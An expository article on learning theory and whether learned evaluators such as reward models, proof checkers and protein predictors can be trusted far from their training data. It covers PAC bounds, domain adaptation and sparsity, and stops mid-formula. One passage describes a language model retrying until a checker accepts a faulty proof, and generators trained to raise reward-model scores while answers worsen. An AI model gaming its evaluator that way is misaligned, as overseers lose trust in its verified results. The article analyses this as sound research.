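# Can learned evaluators of hypotheses be trusted far outside their training data, and what does learning theory say?

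## What a learned evaluator is and what its test score promises

A learned evaluator is a computer model that scores new items after training on items that people or other programs have judged. The items may be answers to questions, mathematical proofs, molecules or proposed scientific ideas. Evaluators are useful where judging by hand is slow or expensive, because a trained model can score millions of items in the time an expert needs for a few. Before using an evaluator, its developers normally test it on judged examples kept out of training and report the share it got right.

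Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies when a rule fitted to some examples will hold for others, and it explains how far such a test score can be relied on. Its classical theorems cover new items that come from the same source as the training examples. But people most want evaluators for items that do not, such as proofs of open problems or proteins that nobody has made. Researchers disagree about how much to trust evaluators on these items. Some see no grounds for trust, while others would trust them where the correct rule is simple, where the evaluator may decline to judge, or where people keep supplying new judgements.

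### Three evaluators

A reward model scores the output of a language model. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes the usual training example as a prompt, a response that raters preferred, and a response they liked less. Training adjusts the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x until preferred responses tend to score higher. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained eight such models on 26 million preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). In these models, the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of zero means 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

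A proof checker accepts or rejects a mathematical argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for competition problems, and had 13 human judges mark them correct or incorrect. They then trained a fairly small language model on part of the collection. On 292 proofs kept out of training, the model's majority vote over five attempts matched the human verdict 88.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the same model before training. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 64%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting a faulty candidate (a soundness error) and rejecting a correct one (a completeness error), although the two mistakes have very different consequences.

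The third example is a predictor of protein function. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the predictor takes the sequence and estimates how well the protein will do some job, such as glowing or binding to another molecule. Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, trained a network first on simulated physics and then on laboratory measurements. With only 64 measured variants of green fluorescent protein, they could design new variants that worked. Laboratories cannot measure every variant, because each site can hold any of 20 amino acids. As *Fitness translocation* points out, this gives 20^k variants for k sites, which is about ten trillion for ten sites.

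### Two senses of "hypothesis"

Scientists use "hypothesis" to mean a conjecture about the world, while learning theorists use it to mean a function that training might return. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989), the standard reference, uses the word in the second sense. Both senses can apply when a model judges science. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 720,341 pairs of papers to pick the one with more citations. The research ideas it compares may be hypotheses in the scientist's sense, and the trained model is a hypothesis in the theorist's sense.

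A *candidate* is the thing being judged. The *evaluator* is the function that scores it, or accepts or rejects it. The *function class*, H, is the set of functions from which training picks the evaluator. For a neural network, H contains every function the network could compute under some setting of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The *training distribution* is the source of the judged examples, and the *target distribution* is the source of the candidates the evaluator receives in use.

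### The PAC guarantee

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, laid the foundations of what is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives random examples from a fixed, unknown distribution. Because a random sample can be unrepresentative or miss rare cases, Valiant required only that the learner, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on at most a small fraction of that distribution.

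Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds ten types in unknown proportions. By Valiant's bound, about 2,900 random draws are enough to find, with 99% probability, types that together make up at least 99% of the urn. This holds whatever the proportions are, because a type that never turns up in so many draws is almost certainly too rare to matter much. The guarantee applies only to the urn that was sampled, since a type that is rare there could make up half of the marbles in another urn.

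For evaluators the set-up is as follows. Let P be the training distribution, and let f be the correct judgement of each candidate. The error of an evaluator h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x comes at random from P. Assume that H is finite and contains f, and that the learner is *consistent*, meaning that it returns some function in H that agrees with all m training labels. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator's error is at most ε, provided that

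m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Blumer and colleagues also give the proof, which is short. Call a function bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad function agrees with f on one random training example with probability less than 1 − ε. This step requires the training and target examples to come from the same distribution. The examples are independent, so a bad function agrees with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

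That one step needs the assumption because "bad" has to mean bad on the candidates the evaluator will receive in use, and the proof infers from this that each training example has a better than ε chance of exposing the function. The inference fails if the target distribution is some Q other than the training distribution P. A function can be wrong on half of Q and on none of P, and then no number of examples from P will expose it. The rest of the proof concerns only the training sample, so it holds for any target distribution. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) compare the assumption to an exam that contains only the kinds of problem covered in class.

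When its assumptions hold, the bound guarantees low error from relatively few examples. For a class of 2^100 functions (about 10^30), which is as many as 100 bits can describe, and ε = δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so m is 73.9/0.01, or about 7,400. With that many examples, we can be 99% sure that the chosen function's error is no greater than 1%. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of examples only to about 8,300, whereas halving ε doubles it. The bound does not depend on the number of possible candidates.

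Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) proved the same bound in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* for evaluators that read an argument step by step and must find the first faulty step. The bound again holds for arguments from the same distribution as the training examples.

The formula is useless in this form for a modern network. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each belongs to a class of up to 2^(128 billion) functions, for which the bound requires nearly nine trillion examples, more judged proofs than anyone has. The assumption of perfect labels is also unrealistic. Dekoninck and colleagues had about a tenth of their proofs graded twice, found that the judges agreed on 90.4% of them, and inferred that each judge errs about 5% of the time. Blumer and colleagues point to more robust bounds for noisy data, in which the number of examples grows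 with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

A held-out test makes the size of the function class irrelevant, because the evaluator is a single fixed function once training is over, so |H| = 1 and ln|H| = 0. By the same formula, 461 test examples without a mistake would give 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. If there are mistakes, the score is subject to ordinary sampling error. A score of 88.1% on 292 proofs has a 95% margin of error of just under four points either way, and somewhat more if several of the proofs answer the same problem.

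So the proof checker's score supports a claim of roughly 84 to 92% agreement with human judges on further proofs of the same kind. Those proofs cover a narrow range, since all are solutions by six language models to competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that the shared source of training and test proofs may inflate the figure. The checker did less well on proofs from a different source, though it still beat the untrained model. Similarly, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the field's standard test, did not reliably bring better results on seven newer tests.

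### VC dimension

Many function classes are infinite, so counting their members does not help. The relevant quantity is the number of different patterns of judgement the class can produce on a given set of candidates. A class *shatters* a set of candidates if, for every way of labelling them accept or reject, some function in the class yields those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

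Some evaluators accept a candidate if a single measurement lies between two cut-offs. There are infinitely many such evaluators, but the class has a VC dimension of only 2. Given two candidates with different measurements, cut-offs can be chosen to accept both, neither, or either one alone, so the class shatters the pair. It cannot shatter three candidates, because no interval can include the outer two and exclude the middle one. If an evaluator may use up to s separate intervals, the dimension rises to 2s, and with no limit on the number of intervals it is infinite. Evaluators that use a flat boundary in the space of n measurements have dimension n + 1.

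Blumer and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, a class is learnable in the PAC sense for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. A consistent learner then needs at most

m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For the interval evaluators, with ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 16,600. The constants are loose. Blumer and colleagues also treat a rule for "medium build" that sets limits on both height and weight, a class of dimension 4. The general formula asks for some 33,000 examples, and a direct argument for about 2,400.

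Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues showed in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that in the worst case any learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε, so the growth with d is not an artefact of the proof. The reason is that when a class shatters a set of candidates, the correct labels of some of them do not constrain the labels of the rest. For each unseen candidate in the set, half of the functions that fit the data accept it and half reject it. A finite VC dimension limits how often this can happen on the training distribution, but it does not make the target distribution more similar to the training one. Like the bound for finite classes, the theorem for d assumes that the two distributions are the same.

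### How the target can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and target distributions. In *covariate shift*, the candidates change but the correct judgement of each one stays the same. Proof checking is a clear example. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it, so a checker that moves from school competitions to research papers is given different proofs to judge by the same standard.

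Sometimes the *correct labels* change instead. Two of Gelman and colleagues' datasets cover the same protein, DLG4. One records how abundant each variant is, and the other records how well it binds. An evaluator trained on abundance and then used to predict binding could be wrong about many sequences, even if they were exactly the ones it trained on. The correct labels may also change over time for Tong and colleagues' evaluator, if researchers' citation habits drift. Detecting such a change requires new labels, because the candidates may look the same as before.

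The *support* of a distribution is the region of candidates to which it gives positive probability, and a shift can produce candidates outside it. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the data reports the correct animal every time. Another reports the correct animal if the pixel is red and the opposite animal if it is not. The rules agree on every training photograph but disagree whenever the pixel is not red, and the PAC theorems do not favour the first rule over the second. A candidate can be new and still lie within the support. Almost any fresh proof is absent from every training set, but if the training source could have produced it, it lies within the support and counts towards the error that the bound limits.

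### Three meanings of "far"

People who ask whether an evaluator works "far" from its training data may mean any of three situations, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

The candidates may be *rare* in training. Suppose geometry makes up 1% of a checker's training distribution. A checker with an error of 1% might then be wrong about every geometry proof and nothing else, and it would fail completely in a geometry contest. More training examples will fix this, since rare candidates eventually turn up. The number needed depends on the weight ratio, which compares the probability of an event in training with its probability in use.

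Some kinds of error may be absent from the training data altogether, and then more examples from the same source will not help. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a checker trained on 10,634 proofs, with every step labelled using Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. The faulty steps came from the mistakes of one language model, Claude, and the paper lists their possibly narrow range as a limitation. If Claude never makes some kind of error, a million more of its proofs will contain no example of it. Any trust in the checker's verdict on such an error must then rest on something other than examples, such as an assumption about the form of the correct rule.

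Some test cases are further from the training data than others. Gelman and colleagues measured how well models' rankings of proteins matched the measured rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the training data included other amino acids at a site but not the one being tested, the better models averaged about 0.70 to 0.78. When the site had never varied in training, the best two models scored 0.65 and 0.59.

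Finally, someone may have searched for candidates that the evaluator scores highly. Balcan and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which a language model has its argument rejected, changes the offending step and tries again until the evaluator accepts. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a hundred, and the language model cannot solve the problem. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one faulty proof has passed is 63%, and any proof that passes is faulty. The evaluator's error rate on random proofs has not changed, but retrying until a proof is accepted selects for its errors. This happens even if the attempts stay close to the training data, and it gets worse if they drift away.

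Training a generator against an evaluator is a more powerful search of the same sort, and it can raise a reward model's scores while the answers get worse. The answers do not always get worse, however. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof checker on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a generator to write proofs that the checker would score highly. As the generator improved, they labelled its new proofs and retrained the checker on them. For the hardest problems, they kept refining the best-scoring proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the search reached its limit on rounds. Human experts then graded the selected proofs and judged that 11 of the 12 problems on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, had been completely solved.

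## The case for distrust: no overlap, no guarantee

The most sceptical position is that good test results are no evidence of how well an evaluator will judge candidates unlike any in its training data. A sceptic can hold this view and accept all the PAC theorems, because two evaluators can agree on everything the training distribution produces and disagree about everything else.

### Rules that differ only outside the training data

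Aaronson and colleagues give a minimal version of their red-pixel example, with two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. The correct judgement is x1, and x2 is 0 in every training example. A learner might return the rule x1, or it might return "x1 XOR x2", which equals 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. The two rules give the same output when x2 is 0, but the XOR rule is always wrong when x2 is 1, even if x1 is distributed as it was in training.

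For a proof checker, let x1 be 1 if a proof is valid and let x2 be 1 if it is longer than ten pages. If every training proof is short, four rules fit the data perfectly:

| Rule | Short, valid | Short, faulty | Long, valid | Long, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| x1 XOR x2 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| x1 OR x2 | accept | reject | accept | accept |
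| x1 AND NOT x2 | accept | reject | reject | reject |

The last two rules are easier to believe than a checker that reverses its verdicts on long proofs. One accepts every long proof, including the faulty ones (soundness errors), and the other rejects every long proof, including the valid ones (completeness errors). All four rules score 100% on a held-out test from the same source, because it contains only short proofs.

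The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The two claims differ only in what they predict from that date on, so time corresponds to x2.

Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to a vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", which would strike them as contrived. The XOR example has the same symmetry. If we write z for x1 XOR x2 and describe each candidate by z and x2, the wrong rule is just z, and the right rule becomes z XOR x2. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that we can fix the two distributions,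 the sample and the function class and still not know whether an evaluator will work on the target. That depends on which functions the learning algorithm favours by default.

### A general impossibility result

The argument holds for any number of features. Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, and let A be a region of candidates that P never produces, so that P(A) = 0. Let f be a rule, and let f′ be the rule that agrees with f outside A and gives the opposite verdict inside it. If the function class H contains both, no learner can do well on A both when f is correct and when f′ is.

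The proof relies on all the training examples lying outside A, where f and f′ give the same labels. The learner therefore receives the same data whether f or f′ is correct, and returns the same evaluator h. On each candidate in A, h is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its target errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least Q(A), so at least one of them is Q(A)/2 or more. When the whole target distribution lies in A, that error is at least one half, which is no better than tossing a coin. For a learner that makes random choices, the same reasoning applies to its average error.

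The proof does not depend on the number of training examples or the learning algorithm. Neither unlabelled target candidates nor the held-out test score can show which case we are in, because they are the same in both.

The proof requires H to contain f′, and some classes are too restricted to contain it, such as the interval evaluators with their two cut-offs. Suppose the training measurements run from 0 to 10 and the correct interval is 3 to 7. With enough examples, any interval evaluator that fits the data must reject a candidate measuring 12, because an interval that stretched from the accepted examples to 12 would also include the rejected ones between 7 and 10. If the correct interval is 3 to 15, the training data do not locate the upper cut-off, so evaluators that fit the data can disagree about 12. Large neural networks are not restricted in this way. In the example of the cat and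 dog photographs with a red pixel, Aaronson and colleagues note that a network can represent the wrong rule almost as easily as the right one.

### Partial overlap and the weight ratio

Often the training distribution does produce the target's candidates, but only rarely. The weight ratio measures how rarely, in the worst case:

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

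The weight ratio lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when the training and target distributions are the same. If it is 1/1000, any kind of candidate that makes up at least a fraction ε of the target is at most 1,000 times rarer in training.

Aaronson and colleagues use this ratio to extend the PAC theorem to a different target distribution. The change to the proof is small. Call a function bad if its error on the *target* is at least ε. The candidates it gets wrong form an event E with Q(E) ≥ ε, so P(E) is at least ρε. Each training example therefore has at least a ρε chance of exposing the function, where the original proof had ε. The rest of the proof goes through with ερ in place of ε, and for a finite class it gives

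m ≥ (1/(ερ))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

At a weight ratio of 1/1000, the earlier example with 2^100 functions needs about 7.4 million training examples instead of about 7,400. As ρ approaches 0, the number needed grows without limit, and at ρ = 0 no number of examples is enough.

In the geometry contest from the previous section, the weight ratio is 1/100, since geometry makes up 1% of training and all of the target. The bound then requires about 740,000 training proofs, of which about 7,400 will be about geometry, the same as the original number. A low weight ratio doesn't change how many relevant examples are needed, but it takes more training data to get them.

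The definition ignores events rarer than ε, so it can tolerate a small share of target candidates that training never produces. Suppose this share is 0.5% and the rest follow the training distribution. For a target error of 1%, the worst event combines the unseen 0.5% with another 0.5% that training does cover, so ρ is about one half and the number of examples only doubles. For a target error of 0.5%, ρ is 0 and there is no guarantee.

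Candidates built from familiar parts can still have a tiny weight ratio. Suppose each of 20 techniques appears in half of the training proofs, independently of the others, and the target consists of proofs that use all 20. The weight ratio is then 1/2^20, or about one in a million, and the bound rises to nearly eight billion examples. New scientific work often combines known methods in this way, so the familiarity of each method is little evidence of the overlap that the theorem requires.

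Aaronson and colleagues themselves regard the theorem as too weak for most practical purposes, because ρ may well be 0 in the cases people care about. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the share of target candidates that the evaluator gets wrong, and a small share of errors can still do great damage if someone searches for the candidates with the highest scores.

### A bound that does not require overlap

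The weight ratio compares P and Q on every possible event, including events that make no difference to any function in H. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a comparison that depends on H. Their bound holds for every evaluator h in the class:

target error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + ½d + λ.

The *training-distribution error* is what an ordinary held-out test estimates.

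The *discrepancy*, d, measures how differently pairs of functions in H can behave on the two distributions. Each pair has a gap between how often its two functions disagree on candidates from P and how often they disagree on candidates from Q. The discrepancy is twice the largest gap for any pair. The name comes from Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), who extended the idea to other measures of error in *Domain Adaptation*. Their definition leaves out the factor of 2, so their distance equals ½d.

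The *joint error*, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single function in H can achieve. It is small only if some function in H does well on both.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function with the lowest joint error. If h is wrong about a target candidate, then either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d more than the rate at which they disagree on P. They can disagree on P only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Since the source and target errors of h* add up to λ, the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ.

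If a checker has an error of 2% on its training distribution, half the discrepancy is 10%, and λ is 3%, then its target error is at most 15%. The difficulty is finding these numbers. The discrepancy can be estimated without labels, using samples of candidates from both distributions. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that this means training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The more accurate the best such classifier is, the larger the discrepancy. The classifier must be a rule that marks where two functions in H disagree.

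The estimate's margin of error can be wide. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 unlabelled candidates from each distribution, the survey's formula adds 20 percentage points to the bound at 99% confidence. A richer class widens the margin and can also raise the discrepancy itself, because it contains more pairs of functions that might disagree in the target.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) point out in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* that estimating λ takes labels from both distributions. Without labels from the target, a developer can estimate the first two terms but has to assume a value for the third, λ. Germain and colleagues also derive a bound that replaces λ with a term measuring how much of the target lies outside the region that training covers. This bound is useful only if that term is small, so the problem of missing overlap remains.

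### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no learning method can do without even one of these terms. In the paper's setting, the learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled candidates from the target, and may use both in any way. The paper examines three assumptions that people make to justify trust: a small discrepancy, a small λ, and covariate shift.

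Both theorems assume covariate shift, but the first adds only a small λ and the second only a small discrepancy. Under mild conditions on H, each shows that there are distributions for which every learner can fail, with any number of labelled and unlabelled examples. For some correct labelling that satisfies the assumptions, the learner's target error is at least one half with probability at least one half. If the discrepancy and λ are both small, the bound above already guarantees low target error when training goes well, even without covariate shift.

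A scaled-up version of one of their examples shows how the second kind of failure happens. It has 2,000 candidates, numbered in order along a line. Training draws evenly from the odd-numbered candidates, which are all faulty, and the target draws evenly from the even-numbered ones, which are all correct. H contains the threshold rules, each of which accepts everything below some cut-off. Two thresholds disagree only about the candidates between their cut-offs, which include almost equal numbers of odd and even candidates. Half the discrepancy is therefore only 1/1000. But a learner can fit the training data perfectly by rejecting everything, and it is then wrong about every target candidate. The problem shows up only in λ, because every threshold's training and target errors add up to about 1.

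This is a covariate shift, because no candidate's label ever changes. The missing overlap isn't essential, since Ben-David and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if each absent candidate had a very small probability. They also explain why covariate shift is such a weak assumption. When there are far more possible candidates than examples, the training and target samples will hardly ever share a candidate, so any labels on the two samples are consistent with covariate shift. Knowing that a proof checker faces only a covariate shift therefore provides no guarantee by itself.

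Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved a related result under assumptions that look very generous. Consider a protein with ten variable sites, which has roughly ten trillion variants. Suppose half of them work, in no regular pattern, and the training data are drawn evenly from all of them. The target data are drawn evenly from either the working half or the non-working half. Every target variant is half as common in training as in the target, which is excellent overlap. The learner only has to choose between accepting everything and rejecting everything, and one labelled target variant would show which is right.

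Without that label, the learner has to find a variant that occurs in both its labelled training sample and its unlabelled target sample, and such coincidences are rare. According to the theorem as Redko and colleagues state it, no method can reliably succeed with fewer than about 2.5 million labelled and unlabelled examples combined, even if we tolerate a 10% error and a 10% chance of failure. This minimum grows with the square root of the number of possible candidates. The weight-ratio theorem is consistent with this because it assumes that some function in H is also correct on the training distribution. Here, neither "accept everything" nor "reject everything" is correct on that distribution. Good overlap is therefore of limited use when the function class cannot express the correct rule.

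### Making the two distributions look alike

The discrepancy is the part of the bound that developers can measure without target labels, so many methods try to reduce it. One method reweights the training examples so that those resembling target candidates count for more. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks, one where reweighting succeeds and one where it fails.

In both tasks the training candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the training labels are "accept" up to 0.7, "reject" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "accept" above 0.9. The target candidates all lie above 0.9, and H again contains the threshold rules. The threshold that best fits the whole training set is 0.7, which rejects every target candidate. Reweighting towards the target moves the threshold to 1, which accepts them all. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero in the first task, where the target labels match the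 training labels, but raises it from zero to 100% in the second, where the correct verdict on target candidates has changed to "reject". Assuming covariate shift would rule out the second task, but the learner receives the same data in both tasks and cannot use the unlabelled target candidates to check that assumption.

Another method works on the evaluator's internal representation, the features that a neural network computes before its output. It trains the network to fit the training labels and to give these features the same distribution for training and target candidates. The first two terms of the bound, computed on those features, can then be close to zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed that the target error can still be as high as 100%.

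In their example, the training candidates lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct rule accepts those above −½. The target candidates lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct rule accepts those below 1½. The single interval from −½ to 1½ is right about both groups, so λ is 0 for a class that contains it. The network then adds 1 to every training candidate and subtracts 1 from every target candidate, so both groups lie evenly between 0 and 1 and no classifier can tell them apart. But the correct rule now accepts the upper half of the training group and the lower half of the target group. An evaluator's verdict at any point is therefore wrong for one of the groups, so its two errors always add up to 1, and lowering its training error raises its target error by the same amount. Matching the groups has reduced the discrepancy to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1.

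The method can also cause errors when the share of correct candidates changes. Suppose half of the training proofs are valid but only 5% of the target proofs are, as might happen when a checker moves from school problems to attempts at open ones. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the checker must accept the same share of each. A checker with no errors in training accepts 50%, so it wrongly accepts at least 45% of the target proofs. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit on the sum of the training and target error rates, which also covers imperfect matching. That limit is weaker, about 10% in this case, and they acknowledge that it may not be the tightest possible.

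They also tested a standard matching method on three collections of digit images that contain the digits in different proportions. In all four transfers from one collection to another, accuracy on the new collection rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. The decline fits the theory, although four transfers between sets of digits are limited evidence about evaluators in general.

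### The reply: worst cases and easy cases

Defenders of learned evaluators can accept all these theorems and still object that they concern worst cases. An impossibility theorem shows that the learner would fail for some possible set of correct labels, but nobody chooses the laws of mathematics or chemistry to make a particular evaluator fail.

The bounds can also give no reassurance when transfer is plainly easy. The earlier example has just two rules, x1 and x1 XOR x2, with x2 equal to 0 in training and 1 in the target. The rules always agree in training and always disagree in the target, so half the discrepancy is 1, its maximum. Both rules have zero training error, and λ is 0 because x1 is right everywhere. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 100%. The XOR rule does have that error, but x1 has none. The bound has to hold for both rules, so it cannot be lower for x1.

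Aaronson and colleagues make this objection with the cat and dog photographs. When the corner pixel changes from red to yellow, the discrepancy is maximal, yet nobody expects a practical system to confuse cats with dogs. The weight ratio has the same problem, since it is 0 if no target photograph has a red corner. They consider a small discrepancy too strong a condition, which practical cases almost never meet. They prove a different guarantee for rules that depend on only a few features.

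The objection is right about the bounds. A limit of 100% gives no information about whether the evaluator will fail or succeed. Similarly, the impossibility proof shows that training data cannot exclude f′, but it doesn't show how likely f′ is. Someone who treated every rule that fits the data as equally probable would expect an error of one half on unseen kinds of candidate, but hardly anyone reasons about emeralds that way.

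The sceptic can still ask what justifies the confidence. We expect emeralds to stay green because of what we know about minerals and how objects behave over time. Examining more emeralds before 2030 would not give us more reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Similarly, a developer who trains a checker on short proofs and trusts it on long ones must believe that training found x1 rather than one of the other three rules in the table, but the checker's score on short proofs would be the same either way.

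## The case for trust: simple rules can hold far away

The impossibility proof in the previous section needs two rules, f and f′, that agree on everything training produces and disagree elsewhere. If we assume that the correct rule is simple, we may be able to rule out f′ as too complicated. The training data may then determine the correct verdict even on candidates quite unlike those in training. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind for rules that depend on few features, rules that a small program can compute, and very smooth functions.

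### Rules that depend on few features

Suppose we describe each candidate by n features. A rule is *k-sparse* if it uses at most k of them. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the correct rule f is k-sparse, and that the learner returns a k-sparse rule h that fits every training label. The learner need not know in advance which features matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of h on the target is then at most ε, provided that

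m ≥ C · ((d + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

Here C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension of the rules available for any one choice of k features. The theorem also requires that the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution in training and in the target. All other features can change in any way. The target may even consist entirely of candidates that training never produces, as when the corner pixel in the cat and dog photographs changes colour.

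The proof first bounds the VC dimension of the class of k-sparse rules. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features, so the class is a union of at most n^k smaller classes, each of VC dimension at most d. Aaronson and colleagues show that such a union has VC dimension at most 4d + 10k ln n, and the ordinary PAC theorem then limits the error of h on the training distribution. f and h can disagree about a candidate only because of features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and in the target, f and h disagree equally often in both, so the error bound also holds on the target.

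The sufficient number of examples grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of features, so irrelevant features add little to it. Suppose the features are yes-or-no and the rule depends on at most k = 3 of them. Each choice of three features allows 256 rules, so 1,000 features give at most 43 billion rules. By the formula for finite classes, with ε = δ = 0.01, about 2,900 examples are enough. With a million features, the number rises only to about 5,000.

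A second version of the theorem requires only partial overlap. It replaces ε with rε, where r is the weight ratio computed from only the features that f or h uses. In the earlier example, proofs combine 20 techniques, each found in half of the training proofs, so r over all 20 would be about one in a million. But if f and h each depend on three techniques, they use at most six between them, and one training proof in 64 contains all six. The number of examples needed for three-feature rules then rises from about 1,700 to at most 110,000, a factor of 64 instead of a million.

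The condition has to cover the features used by the learned rule h and those used by the correct rule f. The XOR rule from the previous section fails when x2 changes, even though the correct rule, x1, does not use x2. If XOR were the correct rule and the learner returned x1, the same change would make x1 wrong. A developer can see which features h uses and compare their distributions without any target labels, but cannot see which features f uses.

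### When sparsity rules out XOR

With k = 1, sparsity rules out XOR. In the earlier table of four rules that fit the short proofs, only the correct one, x1, uses a single feature. The three wrong ones also use x2. Aaronson and colleagues treat the emeralds the same way, because "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on both the stone and the date.

With k = 2, the class includes the XOR rule again, so the learner may return it. The theorem still holds, but it gives no guarantee for that rule, because x2 is now among the features whose distribution must match. Limiting rules to k features therefore excludes this kind of error only if the correct rule uses exactly k. A version of the correct rule that also reverses its output depending on another feature then uses k + 1 features and is excluded.

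Even a tight limit does not exclude a wrong rule that is as sparse as the right one. Suppose half of the training proofs are valid, and the valid ones are exactly those in a polished style. "Accept polished proofs" and "accept valid proofs" then both fit the data with one feature. If half of the target proofs are valid but the polished ones are now exactly the faulty ones, the first rule is wrong every time. Each feature on its own has the same distribution as before. Only their joint distribution has changed, which is why the theorem's condition concerns it.

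Sparsity also depends on the choice of features, and in Goodman's alternative vocabulary the wrong rule is the sparser one. Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence. They assume that experience reaches us through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, without deriving those features from anything more basic.

### Few directions instead of few features

Some simple rules are not sparse. A rule that accepts a candidate when the average of 100 measurements exceeds a cut-off depends on 100 features, but only through their average. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in this way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to what they call *subspace juntas*, which are rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx). Here W is a table of weights that turns the n features into k weighted sums, and g evaluates the candidate from those sums.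 The condition on the distributions now applies only to the directions that f or h uses, so the candidates may change arbitrarily in all other directions.

The class of possible functions g needs careful limits. Suppose g accepts a number when its whole-number part is odd. This single function has a VC dimension of zero, but by adjusting the weights, a learner can make it label any number of suitably spaced points in every possible way, because the binary digits of a weight can store the labels. The combined class therefore has infinite VC dimension, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

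If g instead combines t polynomial boundaries of degree at most ℓ, the VC dimension is at most

2(kn + t·C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) log₂(12t(ℓ+1)),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. For one quadratic boundary, three directions and 1,000 features, this is about 31,000. A quadratic boundary in three of the original features has a limit of about 250, and one in all 1,000 features has a limit of about 500,000. Searching over directions is thus much more expensive than searching over features, since the cost grows with n instead of log n. Aaronson and colleagues note that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, because flat boundaries through the origin already have dimension n.

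This extension also weakens the defence against XOR. For yes-or-no features, x1 XOR x2 is 1 exactly when x1 + x2 = 1, so it depends on a single direction. A learner restricted to one direction can still return XOR if g may accept an interval. If g may use only one cut-off, the learner cannot return XOR, but it can still return x1 OR x2, which is 1 whenever the sum is at least 1. A notion of simplicity that allows any weighted mixture of the features therefore admits some wrong rules that the stricter notion excluded.

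### Imperfect labels

The theorems so far assume that some sparse rule matches every label. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version without that assumption. Let *opt* be the lowest training-distribution error of any rule in the class, and let λ be the joint error from the previous section. A learner that makes as few mistakes as possible on its sample then satisfies

target error ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

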